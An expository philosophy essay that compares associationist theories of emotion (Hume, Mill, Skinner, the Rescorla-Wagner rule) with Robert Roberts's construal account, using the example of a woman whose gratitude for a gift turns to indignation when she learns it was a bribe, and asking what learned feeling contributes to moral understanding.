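# Associationist and construal accounts of emotion, and whether learned feeling can amount to moral understanding

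## The two accounts and the question between them

Associationist and construal accounts are rival explanations of what an emotion is. An associationist holds that an emotion is a pleasant or unpleasant feeling that experience has attached to something, such as a place, a person or a kind of act. A construal theorist holds that an emotion is a way of seeing a situation as one where something the person cares about appears to be at stake. Philosophers and psychologists have no agreed definition of emotion. They have variously put feeling, evaluation or motivation at the centre, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), each choice runs into counterexamples. The disagreement matters for ethics because people seem to discover much about right and wrong through feelings such as indignation at someone else's swindle or guilt about their own. If such feelings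 are only learned likes and dislikes, it isn't obvious that having good ones amounts to understanding anything.

Suppose a woman's employer gives her a watch. She is grateful and wonders how to return the kindness. A week later she learns that he gave it to her to keep her quiet. He has been cheating one of her colleagues out of wages, and she had seen the false time sheets without thinking much about them. Her gratitude turns to indignation. The watch works as well and is worth as much as before, and she has learned only what he was doing and why he gave it to her.

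An associationist describes this as a change in the feelings the situation sets off. Over the woman's life, presents and the people who gave them have gone together with pleasure, so a present from her employer sets off a pleasant feeling that influences her view of him. Bribes and cheating have gone together with unpleasant things: scoldings, other people's disgust, and losses of her own. When she learns what the watch was for, she thinks of a bribe, and that thought brings an unpleasant feeling strong enough to overwhelm the pleasant one. She doesn't need a series of bad experiences with watches, because the links already existed and the news only changed which ones became active. The associationist can also take the man's motive into account. Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century work that first set out learning by association in any detail, observed that we feel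 no "ties of gratitude" to someone who helps us by accident, since we judge actions by the intention behind them.

A construal theorist would say that this description leaves out what changed. Robert C. Roberts is the philosopher most closely identified with the construal account, and Roberts and Telech (2019), in *The Moral Psychology of Gratitude*, describe gratitude as a joyful attitude in which one person sees another as having benefited her out of goodwill. The goodwill is part of what gratitude is about. A person can be glad of a stroke of luck, or of a malicious act that happens to turn out well for her, but neither gives her anyone to be grateful to. At first the woman saw a giver, a gift, and herself as someone he wished well. After the news about the time sheets, she sees the same man, with the same watch, as someone trying to use her. Roberts and Telech treat resentment as in many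 respects the mirror image of gratitude, an angry attitude in which one person sees another as having slighted or harmed her through ill will or indifference. The woman's indignation is closely related to resentment. She can feel it because she cares about her colleague's wages and about not being bought, whereas a woman who cared about neither could learn the same fact and be rather pleased with what she was offered.

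Any account also has to accommodate the fact that her first gratitude was a mistake, although she had no way of knowing it. Most philosophers allow a benefactor to have mixed motives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* records, but several argue that someone who gives in order to be able to demand a return is really making a loan, and that gratitude can lapse when the giver later uses the gift to manipulate. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object really has the character that the emotion attributes to it, as fear fits what is dangerous. The employer had his return in mind from the start, so her gratitude was not fitting, and her indignation is. A liking for chocolate does not seem open to correction in this way. She may also go on being glad to own a good watch, without any mistake. Gladness about having a thing is therefore different from gratitude to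 a person, though both are pleasant and the watch occasioned both.

### Terms

Affect is pleasant or unpleasant feeling, considered apart from any thought about its object. A person can feel low on a grey morning without feeling low about anything. Valence is the positive or negative direction of a feeling or an evaluation. Both notions are deliberately coarse. The psychologist James Russell maps what he calls core affect along two dimensions, from displeasure to pleasure and from sleepy to activated. Fear and anger are close together on this map because both are unpleasant and activated. Something else must distinguish them, and the two accounts disagree about what it is.

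An emotion is an episode such as fear, gratitude or indignation. It typically includes an evaluation of a situation, a feeling, changes in the body and an inclination to act. This description is neutral between the two accounts, which differ over which part makes the episode the emotion it is. A concern is a lasting care, attachment or interest that makes a situation matter to someone. To construe is to perceive or grasp one thing in terms of another, as when someone hears a remark as an insult. Roberts combines these two ideas and calls emotions "concern-based construals". On his view, when a father who wants his daughter to be safe sees a fire near her as dangerous, his fear is that way of seeing the fire.

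Practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is the capacity to see what matters in a situation, judge it well and act accordingly. *Emotions and Practical Wisdom* (Roberts 2017), a conference paper circulated as work in progress, takes it to cover more than decisions about what to do. In Roberts's view, a practically wise person also judges other people well, recognizes when her own emotions are misleading her, and knows something about how to raise good children.

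Moral understanding is a grasp of why something is right or wrong, beyond knowing that it is. The woman might know from her sister that taking the watch would be wrong, and still have no idea why. Roberts adds that a student could learn to sort acts correctly into just and unjust in a college class on moral reasoning without getting any better at moral perception. On his view, the student lacks an appreciation of moral import, meaning that the injustice does not strike her as deplorable. Grasping a reason is different from being struck by it, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can fully do one without the other.

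### The charge against associationism

Roberts and Pelser (2017) state the conflict most sharply, in *Emotions, Character, and Associationist Psychology*. They begin with the ways virtues involve emotions. Compassionate or just people show their virtue partly by feeling certain emotions. Courageous or self-controlled people show theirs by managing emotions or getting past them, and humble people by not feeling a certain range of emotions. Each of these emotions has a definite character, which Roberts and Pelser trace to what they call its logic or grammar, the conceptual pattern that makes it the kind of emotion it is. Gratitude, for example, needs a benefactor, a benefit and a beneficiary in the right relations. Virtuous people are attuned to such patterns, whether or not they can spell them out, and Roberts and Pelser consider this attunement one of the major dimensions of practical wisdom.

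Roberts and Pelser object that an associationist psychology, which they specify as "behaviorist or Humean", tries to reduce all this to associations or correlations between affect and various things. Behaviourists such as Skinner focused on the consequences that reinforce behaviour, while Hume focused on how one idea or feeling calls up another. Roberts and Pelser argue that neither approach can account for the grammar, and they conclude that such a psychology is "fundamentally unfit to represent practical wisdom" or the moral life.

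This strong conclusion implies that more or better associations would not help, because they are the wrong kind of thing. If it is correct, a person whose likes and dislikes had been perfectly trained, so that she warmed to every kindness and recoiled from every bribe, could still lack what wisdom consists in. The argument depends on the word "reduce". So far, it gives no reason to reject the view of an associationist who denies that emotions are nothing more than links between feelings and things. Whether she is entitled to deny this depends on which of the several claims called "associationism" she holds.

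### Three claims under one name

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* treats associationism as a family of separable theses. Three of them matter for emotion.

One thesis is about learning. People and other animals learn by association when experiencing one thing paired with another, or an act paired with its outcome, shapes how they later respond. Another thesis is that the mind stores what it has learned as associative structures. These are bare links through which activating one mental state activates another, and they contain no information about how the two things are related. For most English speakers, "salt" brings up "pepper" in this way. The third thesis is that thoughts follow one another along such links. Somebody notices that the coffee shop is cold and finds herself thinking that Russia should annex Idaho, perhaps only because she associates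 Idaho with cold. The woman with the watch, by contrast, reasons that if he gave it to keep her quiet then he wasn't being kind, that he did give it to keep her quiet, and so that he wasn't being kind. Her conclusion follows from the form of her earlier thoughts, whereas the Idaho thought doesn't follow from the thought before it.

(There is a fourth thesis, about the machinery, on which a network of weighted connections carries out all of this. It settles less than one might expect, since such a network can in principle run a program that manipulates structured, sentence-like representations.)

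The encyclopedia calls a theorist who holds all of these theses a pure associationist, and possibly nobody has ever been one. Still, it is easy to slide from one thesis to the next. In particular, the claim about learning can seem to imply the claim about structure, because it is natural to assume that what someone learns by association must itself be an association.

The same repeated pairings could produce either a bare association or a belief. Consider a child whose picture books are full of green toucans. She may come to link green with toucans, so that thinking of one brings the other to mind, or she may come to think that toucans are green. The link is a fact about the order in which ideas occur to her, not about toucans, and it can be strong or weak but not true or false. Her brother, who spent the afternoon insisting that toucans are *not* green, could have formed the same link. The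 thought that a toucan is green attributes a colour to a bird, and looking at the bird might show that it is wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of a father who always cooks as soon as he gets home. His child might merely associate his arrival with dinner, or might believe that if Daddy is home then dinner will come soon.

The difference matters a great deal for moral emotions, because they depend on who did what to whom. The thought that Audrey wronged Max contains the same ideas as the thought that Max wronged Audrey, and a simple bundle of links among "Audrey", "wronged" and "Max" is the same for both. Yet the first thought calls for indignation at Audrey and the second for indignation on her behalf. The woman with the watch needs a still richer thought, that her employer gave it to her *so that* she would keep quiet. If she had only links between employer, present and silence, it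 is hard to see what in her mind would distinguish a bribe from a present that the two of them happened not to mention to anyone.

Links and thoughts also differ in what can change them. By the usual definition, a bare link does not respond to reasons. It weakens only when one thing keeps turning up without the other (extinction) or when a liked thing turns up with something unpleasant instead (counterconditioning). Somebody who has been sick after eating lutefisk will feel queasy at the smell of it, even after learning that the fish was fine and a poison in the sauce caused the sickness. Beliefs, by contrast, are supposed to respond to reasons. This difference can be tested, and Mandelbaum and others have used it to argue that even quick, unreflective likes and dislikes are not bare links.

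### What turns on the gap

Roberts and Pelser argue against the claim about structure, and their argument looks good. If an emotion were a pleasant or unpleasant feeling merely linked to a thing, it could not include a goodwill that turns out to be false. But people who defend the moral importance of learned feeling usually start from the claim about learning, which can be true even if the claim about structure is false. Roberts thinks that we learn our emotions to a large extent. He writes in the conference paper that emotions have a mind of their own, which people usually acquire at least partly through informal conceptual training. So both sides can agree that the woman learned her indignation and still disagree about the structure of what she learned.

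However, an associationist who gives up bare links risks losing part of the appeal of associative learning, which was supposed to copy the regularities of the world into the mind without adding any structure. If a child gets from a string of dinners to an "if... then..." belief, a critic can ask where the "if... then..." came from, and suspect that the learner supplied it. One may then wonder whether association still explains the belief. The construal account is also incomplete, because showing that an adult's gratitude has a grammar does not show how she came by it, let alone that years of pleasant and unpleasant experience could not have supplied it.

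The watch case also favors the construal account a little too much, because a single fact reverses the woman's feeling at once. Suppose that a month later she still warms to her employer when he smiles, and flinches when her brother, who wants nothing from her, hands her a small box. Those feelings seem much more like the one in the lutefisk example. A good theory should cover both parts of the story, and it would be surprising if every feeling that people call an emotion had the same make-up.

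The disagreement then breaks up into four questions, which can be answered separately:

- Do learned feelings answer to meaning? The woman's feeling changed when she found out what the watch was for. Experiments can check how often feelings that people have acquired from experience do that, and how often they wait for new experience.
- What does practical wisdom take? Perhaps well-trained feelings are enough for seeing what matters and acting on it, or perhaps a wise person must also grasp the pattern that makes a bribe a bribe.
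- Does understanding value require caring? Someone might work out that the watch was a bribe, explain correctly why that was wrong, and feel nothing whatever about it. It is unclear whether she would be missing a piece of understanding or only a motive.
- Could a trained machine have moral understanding? Engineers can train a system with examples and rewards, which resembles learning by association. Whether the result could amount to understanding depends on the answers to the other three, and on what the training leaves behind.

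## The associationist account: feelings attached to things by experience

John Locke coined the phrase "association of ideas" in 1700 to describe a fault in people's thinking. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*, he meant connections that come from chance or custom rather than from any natural fit between the ideas, and he saw them as the root of madness. About forty years later, Hume made association a general principle of thought and extended it to the passions, and a line of British writers down to John Stuart Mill took up the project. The project appealed partly because it explained a great deal through experience and assumed little that is inborn.

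The theory is less crude than it sounds when summarized as "a feeling gets attached to a thing." Hume's account of pride, in particular, has many interacting parts.

### How a house makes its owner proud

In *Of Pride and Humility*, a part of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that the thought of oneself can't be enough to cause pride. Pride and humility (by which he means feeling small or ashamed, not modesty) are opposites, yet both are about oneself, so the thought of oneself would cause both equally and they would cancel out. Hume finds two components in the cause of pride, a quality and the thing that has it. When a man is proud of his beautiful house, the quality is the beauty and the thing is the house, considered as *his*. Both are necessary, since a stranger's beautiful house doesn't make him proud, and neither does a house of his own with no good qualities.

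Hume's account then needs two kinds of association. Ideas lead to other ideas that resemble them, were near them in place or time, or are related to them as cause or effect. Feelings lead to other feelings only by resemblance, as when disappointment turns into anger and anger into envy. The mind moves most easily when both kinds of association lead in the same direction. Hume observes that someone smarting from an injury will find a hundred things to be annoyed about, especially in or near the person who injured him.

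With the house, this works as follows:

1. The man looks at his house and its beauty pleases him. So far this is only the pleasure that any visitor might feel.
2. Pride is also a pleasant feeling. Because the two resemble each other, his mind passes easily from the pleasure to pride.
3. Meanwhile the idea of the house leads him to the idea of himself, because he owns it.
4. He himself is what pride is about, so the two movements help each other along, and he feels proud.
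5. Once he feels proud, his attention turns to himself and his own merits.

Hume calls this a double relation of impressions and ideas, where "impressions" means feelings and sensations. His account plausibly predicts that if the house becomes ugly, the man's pride will turn into humility, because he still owns the house but now gets pain from it instead of pleasure. If he sells it, its beauty may still please him, but his pride should go because the house is no longer connected to him.

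The scheme also separates emotions that feel equally good. Everyone at a feast may enjoy it, but only the host is proud of it, though Hume admits that some guests later boast of having been there. Joy requires only a pleasing thing with some connection to the person, whereas pride requires the person to think of himself as well. For a similar reason, someone who recovers from a long illness is delighted but hardly ever proud, because so many other people are healthy. Hume's pride has an owner, a thing owned and a quality worth having, in definite relations to each other. This structure looks rather like the grammar of emotions that Roberts and Pelser say a Humean psychology can't account for.

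Hume thinks part of this is inborn, namely how pride feels and that it is directed at the self. But whoever built the first writing desk was surely proud of it, and it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was born with a specific disposition to be proud of writing desks. What people make, what they own and what their neighbours lack vary too much for each to have its own inborn disposition. Custom also teaches people how much pride a thing deserves. Hume remarks that someone who suddenly came into the world as an adult would not know how much love or pride to feel about anything.

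Hume's account is weakest in explaining what makes a feeling about something. For Hume, the idea of a man's house brings on pride, which in turn brings on the idea of himself. The pride then seems to be about the man just because he thinks of himself next. But a thought can follow a feeling for many reasons. If pride in his house always made him think of lunch, he still wouldn't be proud of his lunch. Hume would answer that, by nature, pride never occurs without the idea of the self. That makes the connection reliable but doesn't explain what makes it more than a sequence.

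### How a means becomes an end

Mill used association to explain how people come to care about virtue, a concern more lasting than pride. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he defends the view that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. His opponents object that people want virtue for its own sake. Mill agrees that they do, and explains this by saying that association has turned virtue from a means to happiness into an end.

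Mill compares virtue to money. In itself money is no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people first want it for what it will buy. But they associate it with satisfying so many desires that they come to want it for itself. Some want to have it more than to spend it, and go on wanting more even as their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill thinks virtue has the same history. People originally wanted it only as a way to pleasure and, above all, to protection from pain. After enough association they can want it as intensely as anything else, and being without it makes them unhappy. Mill describes it as having become part of their happiness.

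This is also a theory of moral education. Mill says that to strengthen someone's feeble will to do right, one has to make the thought of virtue pleasant to her or the thought of its absence painful. This can be done by associating doing right with pleasure or by getting her to experience the pleasure naturally in it. Once doing right has become a habit, she does it without thinking about pleasure or pain, and will keep doing it even when the pleasure has dwindled.

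In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore accuses Mill of a "naked and glaring contradiction" for arguing that people desire only pleasure and then granting that they also desire virtue and money. Moore may well be right, which would cast serious doubt on Mill's proof of his principle. But Mill's psychology could still be correct, because association might lead people to care about new things whether or not those things all count as parts of happiness.

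A deeper worry is that the same process makes misers. Mill replies that the love of money, power or fame often makes people harmful to others, while nothing makes them such a blessing to others as the love of virtue. He distinguishes these loves by their effects, which leaves open whether the just person sees anything that the miser misses, since each has simply grown fond of what used to be a means. Still, construal theorists, who hold that emotions depend on concerns, can use Mill's account to explain where a concern could come from.

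### Three kinds of conditioning

Mill thought that practised self-observation, helped by observing other people, would settle such questions. Twentieth-century psychologists preferred to study animals, and they distinguished several kinds of associative learning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

In classical conditioning, an animal learns to respond to one thing as it already responds to another. Ivan Pavlov repeatedly sounded a bell when he gave dogs meat powder, which makes dogs salivate without any training. Eventually the bell alone made them salivate. In operant conditioning, an animal learns from the consequences of its own behaviour. Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes that opened when the cat lifted a lever, and the cats learned to lift it. He concluded that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that brought satisfaction and less likely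 to repeat one that brought discomfort, which he called the Law of Effect. Evaluative conditioning changes how much someone likes a thing by pairing it with something she already likes or dislikes. A child who meets ducks only on enjoyable afternoons may grow fond of ducks without learning to expect anything in particular when she sees one.

All three could be affecting the woman whose employer gave her the watch. Perhaps her stomach tightens at footsteps in the corridor because her last manager's footsteps came before a scolding. She may have learned to laugh at her employer's jokes because it put him in a good mood. She may dislike a certain aftershave only because her last manager wore it.

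### Value without feeling

Thorndike's law mentions satisfaction and discomfort, but B. F. Skinner, the main developer of operant conditioning, defined reinforcers without mentioning feelings. He defined a positive reinforcer as something that strengthens the behaviour it follows, and a negative reinforcer as something whose removal strengthens behaviour. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he wrote that "Good things are positive reinforcers" and identified bad things with negative reinforcers. In *Cumulative Record*, a collection of his papers, he claimed that any list of values is a list of reinforcers.

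As Rottschaefer (1982) explains Skinner's view in *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory*, nutritious food reinforces eating because it keeps the organism working well, and ultimately because that helps the species survive, not because it tastes good. Pleasure may accompany a reinforcer and can be a clue to one, but it doesn't make something a reinforcer. Rottschaefer complains that three of Skinner's philosophical critics misread him as holding the old view that good things are the pleasant ones.

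Skinner also rejects the idea that emotions are inner causes. In his 1953 textbook *Science and Human Behavior*, he calls them "fictional causes" of behaviour. For Skinner, calling a man angry means that he is more likely than usual to strike, insult or injure, and less likely to help or comfort. If the man strikes someone, Skinner thinks the cause is whatever happened to him, not his anger. He points out that people confidently call the writer of a letter angry without knowing anything about his pulse or the colour of his face. Researchers at the time had also not found a distinctive bodily pattern for each emotion.

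Skinner explains morality in the same way. On his account, calling an act wrong or sinful is a way of making even its early stages aversive, so that whatever gets a person away from them is reinforcing. A single pairing may be enough, and the effect can long outlast the original punishment. Skinner denied that this deprives people of their feelings, writing in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* that it "simply puts feelings in their proper place".

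Hume holds that the pleasant sensation is the "very being and essence" of pride, whereas Skinner treats the sensation as a by-product. Roberts and Pelser argue against behaviourists and Humeans alike that pleasure and pain are too coarse to make up gratitude. This objection fits Hume and Mill much better than Skinner, who never tried to make gratitude out of pleasure and pain. A critic of Skinner would have to argue instead that no set of tendencies to behave amounts to gratitude, or that a grateful person's behaviour makes no sense without her thoughts about the giver.

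Skinner's theory of value faces a separate difficulty, because bad conduct can also be reinforced, as when a successful swindle reinforces swindling. Rottschaefer replies that Skinner was interested in what reinforces human beings generally, as part of a well-functioning life and a lasting society, and not in whatever happens to reinforce a sadist. That is reasonable, but it makes survival and good functioning the standard for telling good reinforcers from bad, much as Mill uses the general happiness to separate virtue from avarice. John Staddon, in *Values*, rejects even this standard. He agrees that a culture's success depends on its values, but says that people mostly cannot predict which values will succeed, and that behavioural science does not supply ideas of good and bad. If Staddon is right, Skinner may have explained how people come to value things without showing which things are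 worth valuing.

### Why pairing is not enough

Early associationists mostly assumed that things become linked by occurring together. In the late 1960s, psychologists found that this assumption was wrong, or at least badly incomplete.

Leon Kamin trained rats to expect an electric shock after a light. He then played a sound with the light, and the shock still followed. When he later played the sound alone, the rats did not expect a shock, even though one had followed the sound every time before. Their earlier learning about the light had blocked any learning about the sound.

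Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that explains why:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between a cue and an outcome, or roughly how strongly the animal expects the outcome when it meets that cue. ΔV is the change in V on a single trial. α depends on the cue and is higher for a bright light than for a dim one. β depends on the outcome and sets how fast the animal learns about outcomes of that kind. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and is zero on trials when the outcome doesn't occur. ΣV is the sum of V for *all* the cues present, or how strongly the animal already expects the outcome. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected.

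Suppose that αβ is 0.3 and λ is 1, and that an animal meets a light followed by a shock for the first time.

| Pairing | Expected beforehand (ΣV) | Prediction error (λ − ΣV) | Gain (0.3 × error) | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |

Each pairing closes 30% of the remaining gap, so the animal learns less each time as the shock becomes less surprising. After ten pairings, V is about 0.97. If the shocks then stop, λ drops to zero, the error becomes negative and V falls.

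If the light reaches its full strength of 1 before the sound is added, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the sound gains 0.3 × 0 = 0 on every trial. If the sound is added after only three pairings, the error is 0.343, and the sound gains about 0.10 on its first trial. If the light and sound are presented together from the start and are equally noticeable, each ends up with half the total strength. How much an animal learns about a cue therefore depends on which other cues are present and on what the animal already knows.

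Rescorla had made a related point in 1968. Whenever he sounded a tone for rats, he also shocked them, but he gave them other shocks without the tone. The rats connected the shocks with the place where they happened, not with the tone. The rule can explain this by treating the place as another cue. Because the place is present at every shock, it can gain the strength that the tone would otherwise have gained.

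In these experiments, a cue gains strength when it helps the animal predict something it would otherwise have failed to predict. A boy whose grandmother always brings sweets may light up at the sight of her. If she starts wearing a yellow hat on her visits, this rule implies that he won't learn to light up at yellow hats, however often hat and sweets arrive together, because her arrival already predicts sweets. This is a more intelligent sort of learning than linking two ideas through repetition. Feelings acquired this way could be informative about which people and places are likely to bring harm. But predicting harm isn't the same as recognizing a wrong, since taking a bribe is wrong even when nobody will ever find out and it may predict nothing unpleasant.

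Some findings don't fit the rule. It predicts a smooth learning curve, but when Randy Gallistel and his colleagues reanalysed animal experiments, they found that individual animals mostly learn in abrupt steps. The curves had looked smooth because they averaged animals that started learning at different times. Responses that seem to have disappeared, including people's fears, can also return, which suggests that the old link may have survived. And some animals are predisposed to connect certain things. John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water along with a light and a noise, then made them sick with radiation. The rats connected the sickness with the flavour. When the experimenters used shocks instead, rats connected the shocks with the light and noise. Later work found that rats could connect a taste with sickness that began up to twelve hours later.

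Gallistel and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argue that accepting error correction means abandoning associationism, because the theory was meant to require hardly any mental machinery. Defenders of associationism call error correction a refinement. The dispute matters little for the study of emotion, since both sides can agree that people learn from experience what to like and fear.

### What the account explains well

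Animals have at least some emotions, and many of them have no moral concepts. Hume regarded this as one of the best arguments for his view. A dog that has been beaten in a certain place trembles when it comes near, though it sees no danger there now. Peacocks, turkeys and swans carry themselves as if they thought highly of themselves. Animals know nothing of virtue or property, so Hume limits the causes of their pride to bodily qualities such as beauty, strength or speed, but he thinks the mechanism is the same as in people. He claims that his hypothesis is "so simple, and supposes so little reflection and judgment" that it applies to every creature that can feel. The peacock may be weak evidence for this. The dog is better evidence, and so is a baby who dreads the doctor's white coat long before she could explain what a doctor is. Any theory on which fear requires a grasp of danger has to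 explain these two cases.

The account also makes sense of feelings that don't respond to reasoning. Locke noticed that time cures some affections that reason cannot. Skinner describes a man with a phobia of dead birds, who stops eating when he sees one, grows cautious about entering new places and may mistake an old hat on the ground for another. Like queasiness at lutefisk, his fear need not rest on a mistaken theory about what provokes it.

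Associationists have little difficulty explaining moral motivation. Mill held that finding a thing pleasant and desiring it are the same, so a child who has learned to enjoy being honest has learned to want to be honest. For Skinner, emotions are tendencies to act. Philosophers who think of moral understanding as knowledge have to explain why people who have it so often care. Associationists avoid this problem, but they may have trouble explaining what there is to know.

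Finally, the account is economical. Hume compares philosophers who assume a new principle for every new fact about the mind to the astronomers before Copernicus, who built intricate systems to explain the heavens. His own theory explains pride in gardens, horses, wit and courage with the same few parts. Some of these parts are inborn, though, such as the special feeling of pride and its direction towards the self. Garcia's rats also seem to have been born ready to associate sickness with food.

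### Guilt and grief

The most obvious objection is that two kinds of feeling, pleasant and unpleasant, are too few to distinguish the emotions. Suppose two neighbours' dogs are killed on the same road. One man had shut his gate, and his dog jumped over it. The other had left his open. Both men are grieving and may feel equally terrible, but the second also feels guilty. If an emotion were just an unpleasant feeling linked to something, and that something were a dead dog in both cases, nothing would distinguish the two men's emotions.

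Associationists don't have to put it so baldly. Hume counts grief among the direct passions, which arise straightforwardly from pain or pleasure, whereas humility needs an unpleasant quality in something closely connected with oneself. The second man left the gate open himself, so his guilt could be to grief roughly what pride is to joy. Modern associationists can go further, because associations need not be between simple ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a whole proposition can be associated with something else, and quotes Rescorla's conclusion that his animals had formed a representation of a compound and were using that as an associate. The second man's misery could then be linked to the thought *that the dog is dead because I left the gate open*, which his neighbour has no reason to think.

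Behaviourists can look instead at what the men are inclined to do. Both may stay indoors and leave the lead on its hook. The guilty one also avoids his children's eyes, confesses, and buys a spring for the gate. Someone who merely feared his family's anger might do all that too, but we could tell the difference by what would make him stop. If he would lose interest in the gate once he was sure nobody would blame him, it was fear. Skinner concedes that the "subtle emotions" are hard for his account. He treats loneliness, for example, as a mild frustration at having nobody to talk to, but admits that the lovesick, the stranger in a new town and the lost child are each lonely in a different way, and that no single classification covers them.

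These replies seem good enough to defeat the charge that associationists can only count pleasures and pains. But they raise a problem, at least for the Humean. Once the misery is linked to such a detailed thought, the thought is almost all that makes this guilt rather than grief. Associationists and construal theorists would then agree that guilt involves a bad feeling and a thought, but disagree about whether the thought is part of the guilt or only causes the feeling. The difference matters because a mere link could join any feeling to any thought. An odd upbringing might have left a man feeling pleasure at the thought that his dog died through his own carelessness. Mill could rightly say that such a man is dangerous to dogs and probably to his neighbours, but most people would want to say that he had also failed to understand what he did.

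## The construal account: emotions as perceptions of significance

On the construal account, a man who is pleased that his dog died through his own carelessness has misperceived what happened. His pleasure is a way of seeing the death as good news, which it wasn't. Robert C. Roberts worked out this account in *Emotions: An Essay in Aid of Moral Psychology* (2003) and extended it to moral judgement, action and personal relationships in *Emotions in the Moral Life* (2013). In his view, an emotion is a single state in which a situation looks a certain way to someone who cares about it, rather than a thought that sets off a separate feeling.

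### From the duck-rabbit to the jealous husband

The duck-rabbit is a line drawing of a head with two long projections on one side. Viewers who take the projections for a bill see a duck, and those who take them for ears see a rabbit facing the other way. The lines are the same in both cases, but the viewer puts them together differently.

Seeing the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck is a simple example of what Roberts calls a construal. He classes construals as a kind of perception in which "one thing is grasped in terms of something else" (quoted in *Roberts, EMOTIONS*, Snow's 2004 review of the 2003 book). Construals are interpretations, but they don't feel like it. Lacewing explains in *Review of Roberts, R. Emotions* that Roberts denies that people first perceive a neutral object and then add a meaning to it. Most people, for example, have to make an effort to see the duck-rabbit as mere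 lines.

Roberts thinks a construal is an emotion only when it rests on a concern. Seeing a duck isn't an emotion, because the viewer has nothing at stake. By "concern" he means a desire or aversion, or one of the attachments and interests that desires and aversions come from. Some concerns are inborn and others are learned.

Patricia Greenspan describes a suitable case in Hatzimoysis's collection *Philosophy and the Emotions* (2003), although her own theory differs from Roberts's. A man at a party sees his wife exchange glances with another man, and feels jealous anger. On Roberts's account, the anger has these parts:

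1. The husband sees a glance pass between two people. Any other guest could see that much.
2. He sees it in terms of other things, such as what a glance can mean and what he expects of a marriage. It looks to him like a slight.
3. He cares about his wife's loyalty. This concern affects how the glance looks to him, so that he sees it as a slight that *matters*.

Roberts holds that the anger therefore represents both how the situation is arranged (she is encouraging that man) and how important it is, two aspects he calls "inextricably intertwined". Another guest might agree that the glance was a slight, and even that such slights are bad, without being angry. For Roberts, an emotion requires more than recognizing that something has value or disvalue. The value must express a concern of one's own, and that concern must be part of how the thing appears.

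How something appears to a person can also differ from what she believes about it. The husband may be sure that his wife is loyal and still see the glance as a slight. According to Cohen (2014), in *Roberts, EMOTIONS IN THE MORAL LIFE*, Roberts thinks that emotions often come before judgements, as sensory perceptions do, and that a person can decline to believe what her emotion represents.

### The grammar of anger and gratitude

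Roberts calls a sentence that expresses a particular emotion its material proposition. For the husband, this might be "My wife has insulted me by looking at him like that." Different people's angers have different material propositions, but Roberts thinks they share a form, which he calls the defining proposition of anger. Snow quotes it in full. If S is the offender and X is what S did or failed to do, it comes to this:

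- S is to blame for X, and X is an important offence.
- S is bad, or at least to some extent opposed to what is good.
- I am in a moral position to condemn S.
- S deserves to suffer for X.
- May S suffer for X!

An angry person needn't have any of these sentences in mind, but they help to explain what could talk him out of his anger. A friend could tell the husband that his wife was looking at the clock, so there was no offence, that she had something in her eye, that it was only a look, or that he has flirted with her sister himself. Each remark undermines a part of the pattern. None of them would help with anxiety, for which Roberts gives a different pattern, in which something vaguely presents a bad possibility and one wishes to avoid it.

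The pattern for gratitude has three places, for a benefactor, a benefit and a beneficiary, so it fits only gratitude *to* someone. English speakers may also call a woman grateful *that* the bus was on time, although she has no benefactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how philosophers have come to distinguish the two.

Roberts calls this the grammar of an emotion. The verb "give" needs a giver, a gift and a recipient, and a sentence that leaves one out seems incomplete unless the context supplies it. Gratitude likewise needs its three places filled. The grammar explains why some facts bear on an emotion and others don't, even when all are unpleasant.

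It's less clear how Roberts can tell that he has the grammar right. Snow objects that his pattern for anger seems to define *justifiable* anger. This seems correct. People often get angry while knowing they are in no position to condemn anybody, and a toddler can be furious with the person strapping her into a car seat without any view about her own moral standing. Snow also suspects that the patterns vary with culture. Roberts considers whether emotions found among peoples such as the Ilongot of the Philippines are really fear or anger, and concludes that his method can help show where other cultures' emotions match English speakers' and where they differ. Snow thinks this is useful only if Roberts has described the familiar emotions accurately.

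Views of gratitude differ somewhat even between two English-speaking countries. Gulliford and Morgan (2018) gave people in Britain and Australia short stories about benefactors. A benefactor's ulterior motives seemed to reduce gratitude less among young Australians than among young Britons. Australian adults said they would be significantly more grateful than British adults for a rescue attempt that failed. These preliminary findings suggest that people can disagree about how much goodwill, or even how much benefit, gratitude requires.

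Roberts (2015) can accommodate some of this because, in *The Normative and the Empirical in the Study of Gratitude*, he distinguishes norms of genuineness from norms of excellence. The young Australians' gratitude could be genuine but less discriminating than it should be, or they could just be more forgiving. According to *The Concept of Gratitude in Philosophy and Psychology*, he didn't commit himself on whether gratitude has strict conditions or only a prototype, in which case something counts as gratitude if it is similar enough to typical cases. The choice affects his disagreement with associationists, because it is easier to imagine someone learning a loose prototype from many examples than a set of strict conditions.

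### Judgements, perceptions and attitudes

Several philosophers agree with Roberts that emotions concern the significance of things, but disagree about what kind of mental state an emotion is.

Martha Nussbaum holds that emotions are judgements. On a common reading of this view, to be angry with someone is to judge that she has wronged you. Critics object that people can make this judgement calmly, and that animals and babies don't assent to propositions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Nussbaum replies by broadening the idea of judgement to include a wordless acceptance of how the world seems, and by allowing that someone can hold two contradictory judgements at once. On Roberts's view, the husband can see the glance as a slight without accepting that it was one, so Roberts doesn't need to attribute contradictory judgements to him.

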